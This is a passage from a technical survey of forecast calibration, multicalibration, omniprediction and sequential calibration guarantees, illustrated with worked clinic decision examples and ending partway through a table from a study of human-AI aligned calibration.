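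Computing time can be a greater obstacle than data. The original algorithm checks every group, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a much faster search is possible for some structured collections of groups but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, not in general. With 1,000 groups, Tax and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds per forecast for the original algorithm and 0.02 milliseconds for MCGrad.

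### Who chooses the groups?

Someone who chooses a group after seeing the outcomes can make almost any predictor fail. Hansen and colleagues give the example of all the cases that a predictor classified wrongly. Calibration within that group might require perfect forecasts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the groups to those that a simple rule can identify from the records, such as every combination of four attributes. These groups need not involve race, sex or any other sensitive attribute.

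The best groups to calibrate within depend on the purpose. A regulator concerned about discrimination may insist on calibration for each sex, even if this changes few decisions. A clinic that wants to reduce its losses should look for features that separate patients on opposite sides of its threshold. Designers often do not know which groups matter, and Tax and colleagues report that legal and policy changes can change them. Letting an algorithm search the features for groups reduces this burden, but someone must still choose the features.

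Finer groups also contain fewer cases. If ten yes-or-no features are independent and each splits the population in half, a group defined by all ten contains about one person in a thousand. In a group of 25 patients whose true risk is 10%, there is about a 10% chance that five or more will be sick, which makes the observed frequency at least 20%. The correction would then wrongly lead the clinic to treat the whole group. With 100 patients, the chance of an observed frequency of at least 20% is about 0.2%.

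Guarantees for small groups therefore need much more data or a larger tolerance. In the original bound, reducing the smallest group from half of the population to 1% multiplies the required number of cases by about 350. The group-weighted ECE avoids this increase by weighting each group's error by the group's size. But a value of 0.01 allows an average error of 10 percentage points in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and any error at all in a group that makes up 1%.

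No choice of groups can make up for information missing from the records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn that if a lender records only that applicants belong to a disadvantaged community, multicalibration cannot identify the members who would repay.

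## Can one forecast serve every decision-maker well?

One predictor can serve many decision-makers, each about as well as the best rule in a stated benchmark class would. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) introduced the name omnipredictor for such a predictor in *Omnipredictors*. They had in mind designers who do not know how people will use a forecast. For example, someone might use a forecast of whether they have an infectious disease to decide whether to go for a walk, or whether to work in a nursing home, and the harm from a mistake differs greatly between the two.

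The definition needs a class of losses and a benchmark class of rules, each of which assigns an action to every x. A predictor p is an omnipredictor with error ε if, for every loss ℓ in the first class and every rule c in the second,

E[ℓ(a(p(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε

where a(p(x)) is the best response to the forecast under ℓ. The designer must fix p before anyone names a loss, but the rule c can be the best one for that particular loss.

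The true conditional probabilities satisfy this definition with ε = 0 for every loss and every benchmark class. A calibrated predictor also satisfies it for every loss, provided the benchmark class contains only rules computed from the predictor's forecasts. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* points out that this is the no-regrets guarantee restated. Calibration gives no guarantee against rules that use x. With the 30% forecast for everyone, the clinic loses 700, while the rule "treat patients with a high blood count" loses 450.

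### Two clinics and one predictor

Suppose the first clinic, with its threshold of 20%, and the second, with its threshold of 60%, see the same kinds of patient. Both have the results of the blood test and the scan described earlier, and every patient with a positive scan also has a high blood count:

| Patients | Number | Sick |
|---|---|---|
| Normal count, negative scan | 500 | 50 |
| High count, negative scan | 300 | 110 |
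| High count, positive scan | 200 | 140 |

The benchmark class in this example contains four rules: treat everyone, treat no one, treat patients with a high blood count, and treat patients with a positive scan. The best of these for the first clinic is the blood count rule, with a loss of 450, and the best for the second is the scan rule, with a loss of 500.

A predictor that gives the three groups forecasts of 10%, 37% and 70% matches both. The first clinic treats the patients with forecasts of 37% and 70% and loses 450, and the second treats only those at 70% and loses 500. The earlier comparison of the two tests showed that no predictor based on only one of them serves both clinics this well.

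Training a model for one loss does not generally produce such a predictor. In an example from *Omnipredictors*, the record contains two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the risk is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The first clinic should treat when x₁ is at least a quarter of x₂, and the second when x₁ is at least one and a half times x₂. A model that ranks patients by a single weighted sum of the measurements can match either boundary but not both, because changing the cutoff or recalibrating the model can shift the boundary but cannot change its slope.

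### Why multicalibration is enough for convex losses

Gopalan and colleagues proved in 2021 that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for convex losses that do not change too abruptly. An action here is a number, such as a dose, and a loss is convex if the loss from the average of several doses is never more than the average of their separate losses. Yes-or-no decisions about treatment also fit if the action is the probability of treating, because the expected loss is then a straight-line function of that probability.

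The proof uses a version of multicalibration that applies to numerical rules as well as groups. Within each level set, the covariance between c(x) and the outcome must be at most α in size, for every rule c in the benchmark class. In other words, once we know the forecast, the rule carries almost no further information about who is sick. The proof then changes the rule in two steps and compares the result with the best response:

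1. Among the sick patients in a level set, replace the rule's actions by their average, and do the same among the healthy. Because the loss is convex, this cannot increase it. (No doctor could follow the new rule, which depends on the outcome, but the proof needs it only for comparison.)
2. Replace these two averages by the rule's average over the whole level set. The small covariance means that they were already close to it, so the loss rises by at most 2αB, where B is the most that the loss can change per unit of action.
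3. The rule now takes the same action throughout the level set. The forecast equals the outcome frequency there, so the best response does at least as well as any constant action.

The best response therefore loses at most 2αB more than the original rule.

The clinic's 30% forecast shows where the argument fails without multicalibration. The rule based on the blood count treats 250 of the 300 sick patients and 250 of the 700 healthy ones, for a loss of 450. Replacing this rule with its average means treating half of each group, which raises the loss to 950. By contrast, a rule that treats patients who arrived on odd dates already treats half of each group, so averaging leaves its loss at 950, which is worse than the 700 from the best response.

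Convexity is essential. Suppose each of three symptoms is present in half of all patients, independently of the others, and patients are sick exactly when they have an even number of symptoms. No weighted sum of the symptoms has any covariance with illness, so a forecast of 50% for everyone is multicalibrated for all such sums. But a doctor who guesses that patients are sick if they have two or more symptoms, and healthy otherwise, is right 75% of the time, while a guess based only on the forecast is right half of the time. The doctor's rule applies a cutoff to a sum, and the proof does not cover the jump at the cutoff. To cover it, the designer must make the predictor multicalibrated for the cutoff rules too.

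### Weaker conditions that also work

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives a more direct proof that, as in outcome indistinguishability, uses outcomes simulated from the forecasts. If the simulated outcomes were the real ones, the forecasts would be the true conditional probabilities, and no rule could beat the best response. No benchmark rule can beat it on actual outcomes either if the average losses of the best response and of each benchmark rule are the same on actual outcomes as on simulated ones.

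Calibration takes care of the best response. For a benchmark rule c, the actual average loss minus the simulated one is

E[(ℓ(c(x), 1) − ℓ(c(x), 0)) × (y − p(x))]

This is zero if the predictor is multiaccurate for the function in the first bracket, so the losses and rules determine what the designer has to test. With the 30% forecast, the blood-count rule has a simulated loss of 950 but an actual loss of 450, so the test detects the problem.

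*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) explains the two conditions in terms of joint distributions and extends the result to several outcomes. Calibration means that each combination of forecast and outcome is equally common whether the outcomes are actual or simulated. Multiaccuracy means the same for each combination of rule and outcome. Multicalibration is more demanding because it requires this for each combination of forecast, rule and outcome.

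The earlier example of 400 men and women shows the difference. Its forecasts of 30% and 60% were calibrated and multiaccurate for each sex, but not multicalibrated. The second clinic loses 360 by acting on them. It could not do better with a rule based on sex alone, since treating no one also loses 360 and the other three rules lose at least 510. The predictor is therefore good enough against that benchmark class. However, the clinic would lose only 310 if it used both sex and forecast, and treated only the men with a 60% forecast.

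Which condition is sufficient depends on the losses and the benchmark rules:

| Losses | Benchmark rules | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| All bounded losses | Yes-or-no rules | Calibration, and multiaccuracy for the rules |
| Squared error, logistic loss and similar losses used in regression | Numerical scores | Calibration, and multiaccuracy for the scores |
| Losses that change gradually with the action | Numerical scores | Calibration, and multiaccuracy for the cases whose score lies in any given narrow interval |
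| Convex losses that change gradually | Numerical scores | Multicalibration for the scores |

Gopalan and colleagues satisfy the regression condition by alternating between fitting a regression, which makes the predictor multiaccurate, and recalibrating the predictor. Both steps reduce the squared error, so the process must end. In preliminary experiments with several common losses, the resulting predictor always performed about as well as the best linear model trained for each loss, and sometimes better.

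They also prove that a predictor cannot always meet both conditions if it only passes one weighted sum through an increasing function. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) studies predictors built from such sums under a weaker, one-sided condition.

### Why omniprediction needs less data than multicalibration

Someone with a threshold of 20% can predict their own loss if the forecasts below 20% and those above it are each right on average. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) prove that meeting this condition at every threshold, up to a small error, is enough for omniprediction when combined with multiaccuracy.

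This condition would be the same as full calibration if it allowed no error. The allowance makes it much weaker, because errors in opposite directions at neighbouring forecasts can cancel. The condition is also easier to check, because each side of a threshold usually contains many cases.

Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that methods based on full calibration cannot match this. Even when x is a single number and the predictor has to be multiaccurate only for x itself, reducing both the ECE and the multiaccuracy error to ε takes at least about 1/ε^2.5 cases. The two requirements conflict because calibration is easier with few distinct forecasts, but multiaccuracy may require many to follow how the risk changes with x.

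Omniprediction itself takes only about 1/ε² cases, the same as minimizing a single loss. Reaching this rate with a deterministic predictor took several years. Okoroafor and colleagues reached it with a randomized predictor. Gibbs and Tibshirani removed the randomness for proper losses, which cover everyone who chooses the best response. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) gave a deterministic method for a broader class of losses, but it needed more data. Noarov and Roth then achieved the best rate for that broader class.

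| Source | Predictor | Cases needed, in proportion to | Value at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalan and colleagues (2022) | Deterministic | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 trillion |
| Okoroafor and colleagues | Randomized | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Gibbs and Tibshirani | Deterministic, for proper losses | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Deterministic | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Noarov and Roth | Deterministic | 1/ε² | 400 |

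These figures omit constants, logarithms and a factor that grows with the complexity of the benchmark class, so real requirements are higher. For comparison, the best possible rate for multicalibration is about 1/ε³.

An error of 0.05 for losses between 0 and 1 becomes 0.2 per patient for the first clinic, whose losses go up to 4. Over 1,000 patients, that allows an extra loss of up to 200, which is most of the 250 the clinic lost because of grouping. Reducing that limit to 20 would require about 100 times as many cases.

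The data requirement rises steeply as the number of possible outcomes grows beyond two. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a method that needs about 1/ε^(k+1) cases for k outcomes and an error of ε. At an error of 0.05, that is 160,000 cases for three outcomes and 64 million for five. Any method that relies on calibration and multiaccuracy has this exponential growth. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a way to reduce the computing time for several outcomes when forecasts are made in sequence.

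### Combining the best rules for different thresholds

A natural way to build an omnipredictor is to find the best benchmark rule for each threshold and combine them into one set of forecasts. But these rules can contradict one another. Here is a simulated example from Gibbs and Tibshirani, retold with 1,000 patients and a single measurement:

| Measurement | Patients | Sick | Best rule for a 35% threshold | Best rule for a 75% threshold |
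|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 30 | Do not treat | Treat |
| Medium | 600 | 540 | Treat | Treat |
| High | 300 | 120 | Treat | Do not treat |

Each benchmark rule treats everyone on one side of a cutoff in the measurement and no one on the other. At a threshold of 75%, treating only the medium group would be best, but no benchmark rule can do that. The best available rule also treats the low group, because it is smaller than the high group. Together with the rule for a 35% threshold, this implies that patients with a low measurement have a risk both below 35% and above 75%.

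Gibbs and Tibshirani use the outcomes to resolve such conflicts. Only 30% of the low group are sick, so the forecast should be below 35%. In the medium group, both rules call for treatment, so the forecast should be above 75%. In the high group, the rules together imply a forecast between 35% and 75%.

The combined predictor does better than the benchmark. Suppose someone loses 3 by treating a healthy patient and 1 by leaving a sick one untreated, which gives a treatment threshold of 75%. The best benchmark rule loses 510, while the best response to the combined predictor's forecasts is to treat only the medium group, which loses 330. The full method starts with rules for many thresholds and merges neighbouring rules in pairs until one predictor remains.

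Researchers have run few experiments on omnipredictors. Gibbs and Tibshirani tested theirs on real data from a competition to forecast sales at ten Walmart stores, but the decisions were hypothetical. They predicted whether a store would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day, and their benchmark class was the forecasts of 43 competitors. They used one day's sales to choose the best competitor for each threshold, another day's to combine the competitors' forecasts, and a third day's to test the result. They then measured how far the combined forecast fell short of the chosen competitor at the threshold where the shortfall was largest.

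A method based on calibration and multiaccuracy had the largest shortfall and did worse than the best single competitor. The merging method and a randomized method did better, and about equally well with enough data. With 16 thresholds, the randomized method had almost no shortfall after 25 cases, probably because its starting combination of the competitors' forecasts was already good. These results are for each method at its best setting, which a user would not know in advance. They also do not show whether a shop would have made more money with the forecasts.

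### The same guarantee within groups

Decision-makers may differ in whom they serve as well as in what they lose. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a hospital where an intensive-care doctor, a discharge planner and an actuary all use the same risk forecasts, but each for different patients. A panpredictor gives all of them the omniprediction guarantee within their own groups. For every loss, every benchmark rule c and every group S in a chosen collection,

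E[ℓ(a(p(x)), y) | x in S] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y) | x in S] + ε/√w

where w is the group's share of the population. The benchmark rule can now be the best one for that group as well as for that loss.

The 2021 paper on omnipredictors already derived a guarantee within groups from multicalibration, but panprediction needs only a weaker condition called step calibration. This condition requires that, for any two thresholds, the average forecast be close to the outcome frequency among the cases in a group whose forecast is at most the first threshold and whose benchmark score is at most the second. Noarov and Roth show that a deterministic panpredictor also needs only about 1/ε² cases, and that this requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

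The allowed error is larger in small groups. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the allowed error is 10ε, so limiting it to 0.05 requires an ε of 0.005. Ignoring constants, that takes 40,000 cases, of which about 400 belong to the group. A model trained for that group alone would also need about 400 cases from it, but the same 40,000 cases can serve every other group of that size or larger.

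### The choice of benchmark class

An omnipredictor is only guaranteed to do as well as the best rule in its benchmark class, so it can lead to poor decisions if that class is weak. In the earlier example where risk depends on age and sex together, suppose each benchmark rule can use either one, but not both. The 30% forecast for everyone then meets the definition of an omnipredictor with no allowance for error, because none of these rules does better than treating everyone. Yet the clinic loses 250 more than it would by using age and sex together.

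Making the benchmark class as large as possible would remove this weakness, but the guarantee would then be nearly as hard to achieve as learning the true conditional probabilities. Let D be the average absolute gap between the forecasts and p*. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that, if the benchmark class contains every possible rule, the largest shortfall over all proper losses between 0 and 1 satisfies

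D²/210 ≤ largest shortfall ≤ 2D

A predictor can therefore match every rule for every loss only if its forecasts are close to the true conditional probabilities. Learning those probabilities soon becomes impractical as records grow more detailed. If the risk can vary in any gradual way with ten numerical features, halving D can take about 4,000 times as many cases. So a designer must choose a benchmark class rich enough to include useful rules but simple enough to learn from the available data.

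## What can be guaranteed when forecasts are made one after another?

A forecaster who chooses each forecast partly at random can guarantee a calibrated record in the long run, whatever happens and without knowing anything about the outcomes. Anyone who acts on such forecasts gets the no-regrets guarantee, up to an error that shrinks with time, but the forecasts may contain no information.

When the population is fixed, a designer can estimate frequencies from past cases and expect them to hold for new ones. A sequential forecaster, who announces a probability on each of T days and then sees the outcome, can't rely on this. The climate may change, or an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and the whole record so far may choose each outcome to spoil the forecasts. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every possible sequence of outcomes.

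A level set now consists of all the days with the same forecast, and the record itself supplies the frequencies. If it rained on m(v) of the n(v) days with forecast v, then

ECE = (1/T) × Σᵥ |m(v) − v × n(v)|

Researchers usually report the total error, T × ECE. The forecaster is calibrated in the long run if this total grows more slowly than T. A forecaster could achieve that by reporting the base rate every day, but nobody knows it in advance.

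### Why a predictable forecaster can fail

If the forecaster's method involves no randomness, an opponent can work out each forecast beforehand and make it rain exactly when the forecast is 50% or less. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, as Hu and Wu point out, so the ECE never falls below 0.5.

The weather need not be especially strange for this to happen. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and afterwards reports the share of past days with rain, while the weather simply alternates:

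| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 100% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 60% |
| Weather | Rain | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain | Dry |

Someone who prepares for rain only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day, but would have been right half the time by preparing every day.

In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) proved that no coherent forecaster can be well calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. He was replying to Dawid's theorem that coherent forecasters must expect to be well calibrated. The two results are compatible because such forecasters give probability zero to the sequences on which they would fail.

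### How randomness makes calibration possible

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who may randomize can bring the forecasts and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close together on any sequence of outcomes. The opponent may know the method, including the odds of each forecast, but must choose each outcome without seeing which forecast will be drawn. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result could not be true. The paper was published seven years after the technical report.

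Hart's own proof, from 1995, treats forecasting as a game and has two steps. The first step assumes that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the ECE. Chance differences between the probabilities and the observed frequencies add at most ½ × √(N/T) on average, which is also 1/(2N) when T = N³. The expected ECE is therefore at most 1/N.

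The second step removes the assumption that the forecaster knows the strategy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in a finite game who has a good reply to every strategy of the other player also has a single randomized strategy that is good against all of them. Hart notes that such an inference is normally a fallacy. For example, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The inference is valid here because the game has finitely many moves and both players may randomize. An expected ECE of 0.1 therefore takes 1,000 days, and 0.01 takes a million.

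The minimax argument shows that a suitable strategy exists without constructing one. Other proofs give an explicit strategy, and very little randomness is enough. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives a method that randomizes only between two neighbouring forecasts, so the opponent can predict all but the last digit of the forecast.

The idea is to balance past errors against each other. Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 10% and has this record:

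| Forecast | Days so far | Rainy days expected | Actual rainy days | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 23 | 3 too many |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 19 | 1 too few |

The forecaster now says 40% with probability ¼ and 50% with probability ¾, giving the forecast with the larger error the lower probability. If it rains, saying 40% would increase that forecast's error from 3 to 3.6, while saying 50% would reduce that forecast's error from 1 to 0.5. If it stays dry, the 40% forecast's error would fall to 2.6 or the 50% forecast's error would rise to 1.5, depending on which the forecaster said. With these probabilities, the expected increase and decrease in the sum of squared errors nearly cancel, whichever outcome the opponent chooses.

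Such a pair always exists unless some forecast has no error so far, in which case the forecaster can use that one. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so somewhere in the range there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has been too low and the higher too high.

### Does a calibrated record show knowledge?

Such a procedure needs only past outcomes to produce calibrated forecasts. Suppose the clinic's two kinds of patient keep arriving in random order, and the forecaster sees past outcomes but not the patients' records. About 30% of any large group chosen using only past outcomes will be sick, so any forecast the procedure uses often must end up close to 30% to be calibrated. These forecasts don't distinguish the two kinds of patient, so the clinic does about as badly as it did with a forecast of 30% for everyone.

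More demanding tests of calibration have the same weakness. Such a test might check the forecasts separately on Mondays, or on days after rain. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows the tests in advance can pass all of them at once, even if the list of tests is infinite. Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass a test whatever those probabilities are, an ignorant forecaster can pass it too.

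These proofs don't always provide a practical method. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra later showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the true probabilities pass some tests that no ignorant forecaster can pass in a reasonable amount of computing time (described in Garg, Jung and colleagues, 2023, *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction*).

*The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (Recht, 2026) argues that forecasters can game all the usual measures, including proper losses, without understanding the world. This is right about calibration but needs qualifying for proper losses. A mechanical method can match the best rule in a chosen collection, but its score still depends on the information those rules use. In the earlier example of rain on alternate days, a constant forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25, while forecasts that follow the pattern have an error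 of zero. If rain is as random as a fair coin toss, no method can expect to score below 0.25. *Calibeating* therefore recommends testing experts by squared error instead of calibration alone.

### Calibeating

A forecaster with expertise might still be miscalibrated. Switching to a procedure that guarantees calibration would discard that expertise, and recalibrating the forecasts requires frequencies that are known only afterwards. Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart instead replace each forecast with the frequency of the outcome on earlier days that had the same original forecast. They call this calibeating, because it beats the original forecaster's squared error by the amount due to miscalibration.

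For example, an earlier predictor gave the clinic's low-risk patients a 0% chance of being sick and the high-risk patients 60%, when the actual frequencies were 10% and 50%. As patients arrive, the replacement forecasts move towards 10% and 50%. The original numbers serve only to label the two groups, so "red" and "blue" would have worked equally well.

The cost of not knowing the final frequencies is small. On the i-th day with a given original forecast, the squared gap between the outcome and the average of the earlier outcomes is at most 1. Foster and Hart show that using this running average instead of the final one adds 1/i of that squared gap to the total squared error. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically, the average squared error after t days exceeds that of perfect recalibration by at most

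k × (ln t + 1)/t

where k is the number of different original forecasts. With two forecasts and 10,000 patients, this is about 0.002. The clinic's squared error would therefore be at most about 0.172, compared with 0.18 for the original forecasts. The bound holds for any sequence, even if the frequencies never settle down.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) confirms that no method can improve on this logarithmic rate. The simple procedure does not guarantee calibrated forecasts, but the paper also gives a calibrated forecaster for yes-or-no outcomes that reaches the same rate.

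But a lower squared error does not guarantee better decisions. If the original forecaster gives the same forecast every day, the simple procedure reports the share of past days with rain. In alternating weather, it produces the forecasts in the table above, and someone who decides using a 50% threshold is wrong every day. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) uses a similar example to show that the procedure works for losses that change gradually with the forecast, but not for all yes-or-no decisions.

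Requiring the new forecasts to be calibrated as well still does not ensure good decisions. The clinic's blood test and scan both gave calibrated forecasts with a squared error of 0.17, so the scan calibeats the blood test under the definition. But the first clinic loses 700 with the scan and 450 with the blood test.

Foster and Hart's remedy is complete calibeating, which requires the new forecasts to be calibrated within every group of days that share both the original forecast and the new one. The scan's forecasts don't meet this requirement because the 20% forecast covers both patients with a normal blood count, whose risk is 10%, and patients with a high count, whose risk is about 37%. Forecasts of 10%, 37% and 70%, which use both tests, meet it.

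Complete calibeating is equivalent to guaranteeing that people who see both forecasts lose nothing in the long run by ignoring the original and choosing the best response to the new one. The guarantee covers all bounded utilities. The same method can combine several forecasters by grouping days that have the same combination of forecasts.

### Which regret does each guarantee limit?

Full calibration may take a very long time, so researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that can be achieved sooner. In 2023 Kleinberg, Leme and colleagues proposed U-calibration, which limits only external regret, or how much more a decision maker would have gained by always taking the single action that turned out best overall. The U-calibration error is the largest external regret across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1.

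An example adapted from Hu and Wu shows how much this can leave out. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are sick, and the forecast is 75% for every sick patient and 25% for every healthy one. The clinic's threshold is 20%, so it treats everyone and loses 500. Treating no one would lose 2,000, so the clinic's external regret is zero. Its swap regret is also zero, because it has taken only one action. But the clinic would have lost nothing if it had learned to read 25% as 0%, and CDL counts this avoidable loss of 500.

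The table gives the order of each total error after T rounds, without constants, for yes-or-no outcomes and payoffs between 0 and 1:

| Measure | What the best response is compared with | Best guarantee found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Every rule that uses the forecast | T^0.663 | T^0.544 |
| CDL | Every rule that uses the forecast | √T × log T | √T |
| Swap regret with A actions, for every decision-maker | Consistently replacing each action with another | A × √(T log T) | √T |
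| U-calibration error | The best fixed action | √T | √T |

The √T minimum for regret comes from coin tosses. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the more common side comes up about 5,040 times on average. Someone who guesses each toss expects to be right 5,000 times, so their expected regret against the best fixed guess in hindsight is about 40. No forecaster could have prevented this regret. It grows with √T, and the stronger kinds of regret are at least as large.

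The CDL guarantee comes from Hu and Wu. It limits the same comparison as ECE but grows more slowly, because errors far from a user's threshold do not affect that user's decisions. Because of the logarithm, however, the CDL bound would fall below the ECE bound only after tens of millions of rounds if the omitted constants were equal.

Hu and Wu attribute the swap regret guarantee to Roth and Shi. CDL also limits swap regret, regardless of the number of actions. For someone with only two or three actions to choose from, Roth and Shi's bound may still be the smaller of the two, ignoring constants.

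The √T rate for U-calibration is the best possible in the worst case, but some losses allow a lower rate. In *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that existing methods have regret of order √T even for squared error, where log T is achievable. They also show that a forecaster can avoid this limitation while keeping the guarantee for unknown users.

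### The unsettled rate for full calibration

Foster and Vohra's original bound on the total ECE, of order T^(2/3), stood for more than two decades until *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) lowered the exponent by a tiny amount that the proof did not specify. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to about 9,500, if the constants are equal.

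The improvement comes from making rounding errors cancel. If a forecaster has said 40% on days when the chance of rain was slightly higher, saying 40% on a later day when the chance is below 40% offsets part of the error. Dai and Fishelson analyse a game in which one player marks such errors with plus and minus signs on a row of cells and may erase some earlier signs at each move. The calibration error is lower when fewer signs remain.

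Their proof uses the minimax theorem, so it does not give an efficient forecasting method. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, gives an efficient method that still improves on T^(2/3), but by an unspecified amount.

According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), the proven lower bound on total ECE has also risen, from T^0.5 to T^0.528 in 2021 and then to T^0.54389. No forecaster can therefore guarantee a total ECE of order √T. Forecasters can guarantee this order for the smooth calibration error, which ignores tiny differences between forecasts, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that they can't guarantee a lower one.

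### Many outcomes and many decision-makers

Guarantees weaker than full calibration save many more rounds when there are many possible outcomes. For K outcomes and T rounds, the classical bound on total calibration error is of order T^(K/(K+1)), while *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* credits Kleinberg and colleagues with a bound of K√T on each user's expected external regret. With ten outcomes, and ignoring constants, reducing average calibration error to 0.1 takes about 100 billion rounds, while reducing average external regret to 0.1 takes about 10,000.

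*High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) shows that, for a fixed error, the number of rounds needed for full calibration can grow as a power of the number of outcomes instead of exponentially. But the exponent has to increase as the allowed error shrinks, so high accuracy still requires many rounds.

A forecaster who knows which decisions people face can limit their swap regret without full calibration. Farina and Perdomo consider forecasts of the loss from each action. Suppose the clinic has left some patients untreated. It has no regret about not treating them if the forecasts correctly predicted, on average over those patients, how much treatment would have raised or lowered the loss. The forecaster needs one such test for each way a decision-maker might replace their actions, and can combine the tests of many decision-makers.

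A standard online learning algorithm tracks which tests the forecasts are failing, and the forecaster randomizes to correct the failures. The total error is then no larger than the algorithm's regret, which is typically of order √T after T forecasts. Farina and Perdomo's approach also covers an earlier algorithm by Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, which makes forecasts that are right on average under a chosen set of conditions.

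None of the guarantees in the table requires the forecaster to use patients' records, so the clinic could go on losing 700 per 1,000 patients under any of them. To compete with rules that use the records, the forecaster needs a sequential form of omniprediction or multicalibration. Garg and colleagues show that sequential omniprediction is possible with a total regret of order √T for any finite collection of yes-or-no rules. Multicalibration is harder. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, its total error must be of order T^(2/3) in the worst case, while ordinary calibration can now be achieved with slightly less.

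## When do the assumptions behind the guarantee fail in use?

The no-regrets guarantee can fail when people have evidence besides the forecast, when their decisions change the outcome, or when the population changes. It also does not cover people who want to limit their losses instead of getting the best average result. Recalibration does not solve all these problems, and where decisions change outcomes, it can hide the harm.

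### When people have evidence of their own

Suppose the clinic's software forecasts illness from a blood count that the doctor does not see. The doctor knows whether the patient has a fever, which the software does not. A fever or a high count alone often points to the illness, but the two together usually mean a harmless infection:

| Blood count | Forecast | Fever | Patients | Sick | Loss if treated | Loss if not treated |
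|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | No | 500 | 20 | 480 | 80 |
| Normal | 10% | Yes | 100 | 40 | 60 | 160 |
| High | 30% | No | 200 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| High | 30% | Yes | 200 | 20 | 180 | 80 |

The forecasts are calibrated, since 60 of the 600 patients with a 10% forecast are sick, as are 120 of the 400 with a 30% forecast. The doctor is also right to think that patients with a fever are more likely to be sick, because 20% of them are, compared with 17% of the others.

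A doctor who used only the forecast would lose 520. The best policy treats the two middle groups and loses 320, but it treats feverish patients when the forecast is 10% and leaves them untreated when it is 30%. A doctor whose willingness to treat never falls as the forecast and their own suspicion rise cannot follow that policy. Their best option is to treat the last three groups, for a loss of 420.

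In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that there are infinitely many cases like this, in which the forecast is calibrated and the person's own confidence is sensible, but no such policy is optimal. They call a person rational if a rise in both kinds of confidence never makes them less willing to act. This is a narrow definition, since a doctor who had seen the table would make an exception for the last group. The authors argue that people are unlikely to discover such exceptions. A better model of the same data would not help, because the forecasts in the example are already the true probabilities given the blood count.

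They propose a further requirement, alignment. The outcome must never become less frequent when the forecast and the person's own confidence both stay the same or rise. The example violates this requirement because, among patients with a fever, the frequency of the outcome falls from 40% to 10% as the forecast rises from 10% to 30%.

Multicalibration can produce alignment if the groups are defined by the person's level of confidence. The doctor would tell the software whether they suspect illness, and the software would recalibrate its forecasts separately for patients with and without a fever. The four forecasts would become 4%, 40%, 50% and 10%, and acting on the 20% threshold would give the optimal loss of 320. The groups do not overlap, so ordinary recalibration within each one is enough. But the person must state their confidence before seeing the forecast, and most current systems do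 not prompt them to.

If alignment is only approximate, with violations of at most α, some policy that never reverses in this way still comes within α × (B + 1.5H) of the best policy that uses both kinds of confidence. For the clinic, that bound is 5.5α per patient, or 0.275 when α is 0.05.

### Tests of alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined existing data on four tasks. People judged which period a painting came from, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, which US city a photograph showed, and whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The data contained 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the US, whom the original researchers had told that the AI was 80% accurate. The last three columns give the AUC, which measures how well the forecasts separate positive from negative cases:

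| Task | Largest violation of alignment | ECE | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 0.066 | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
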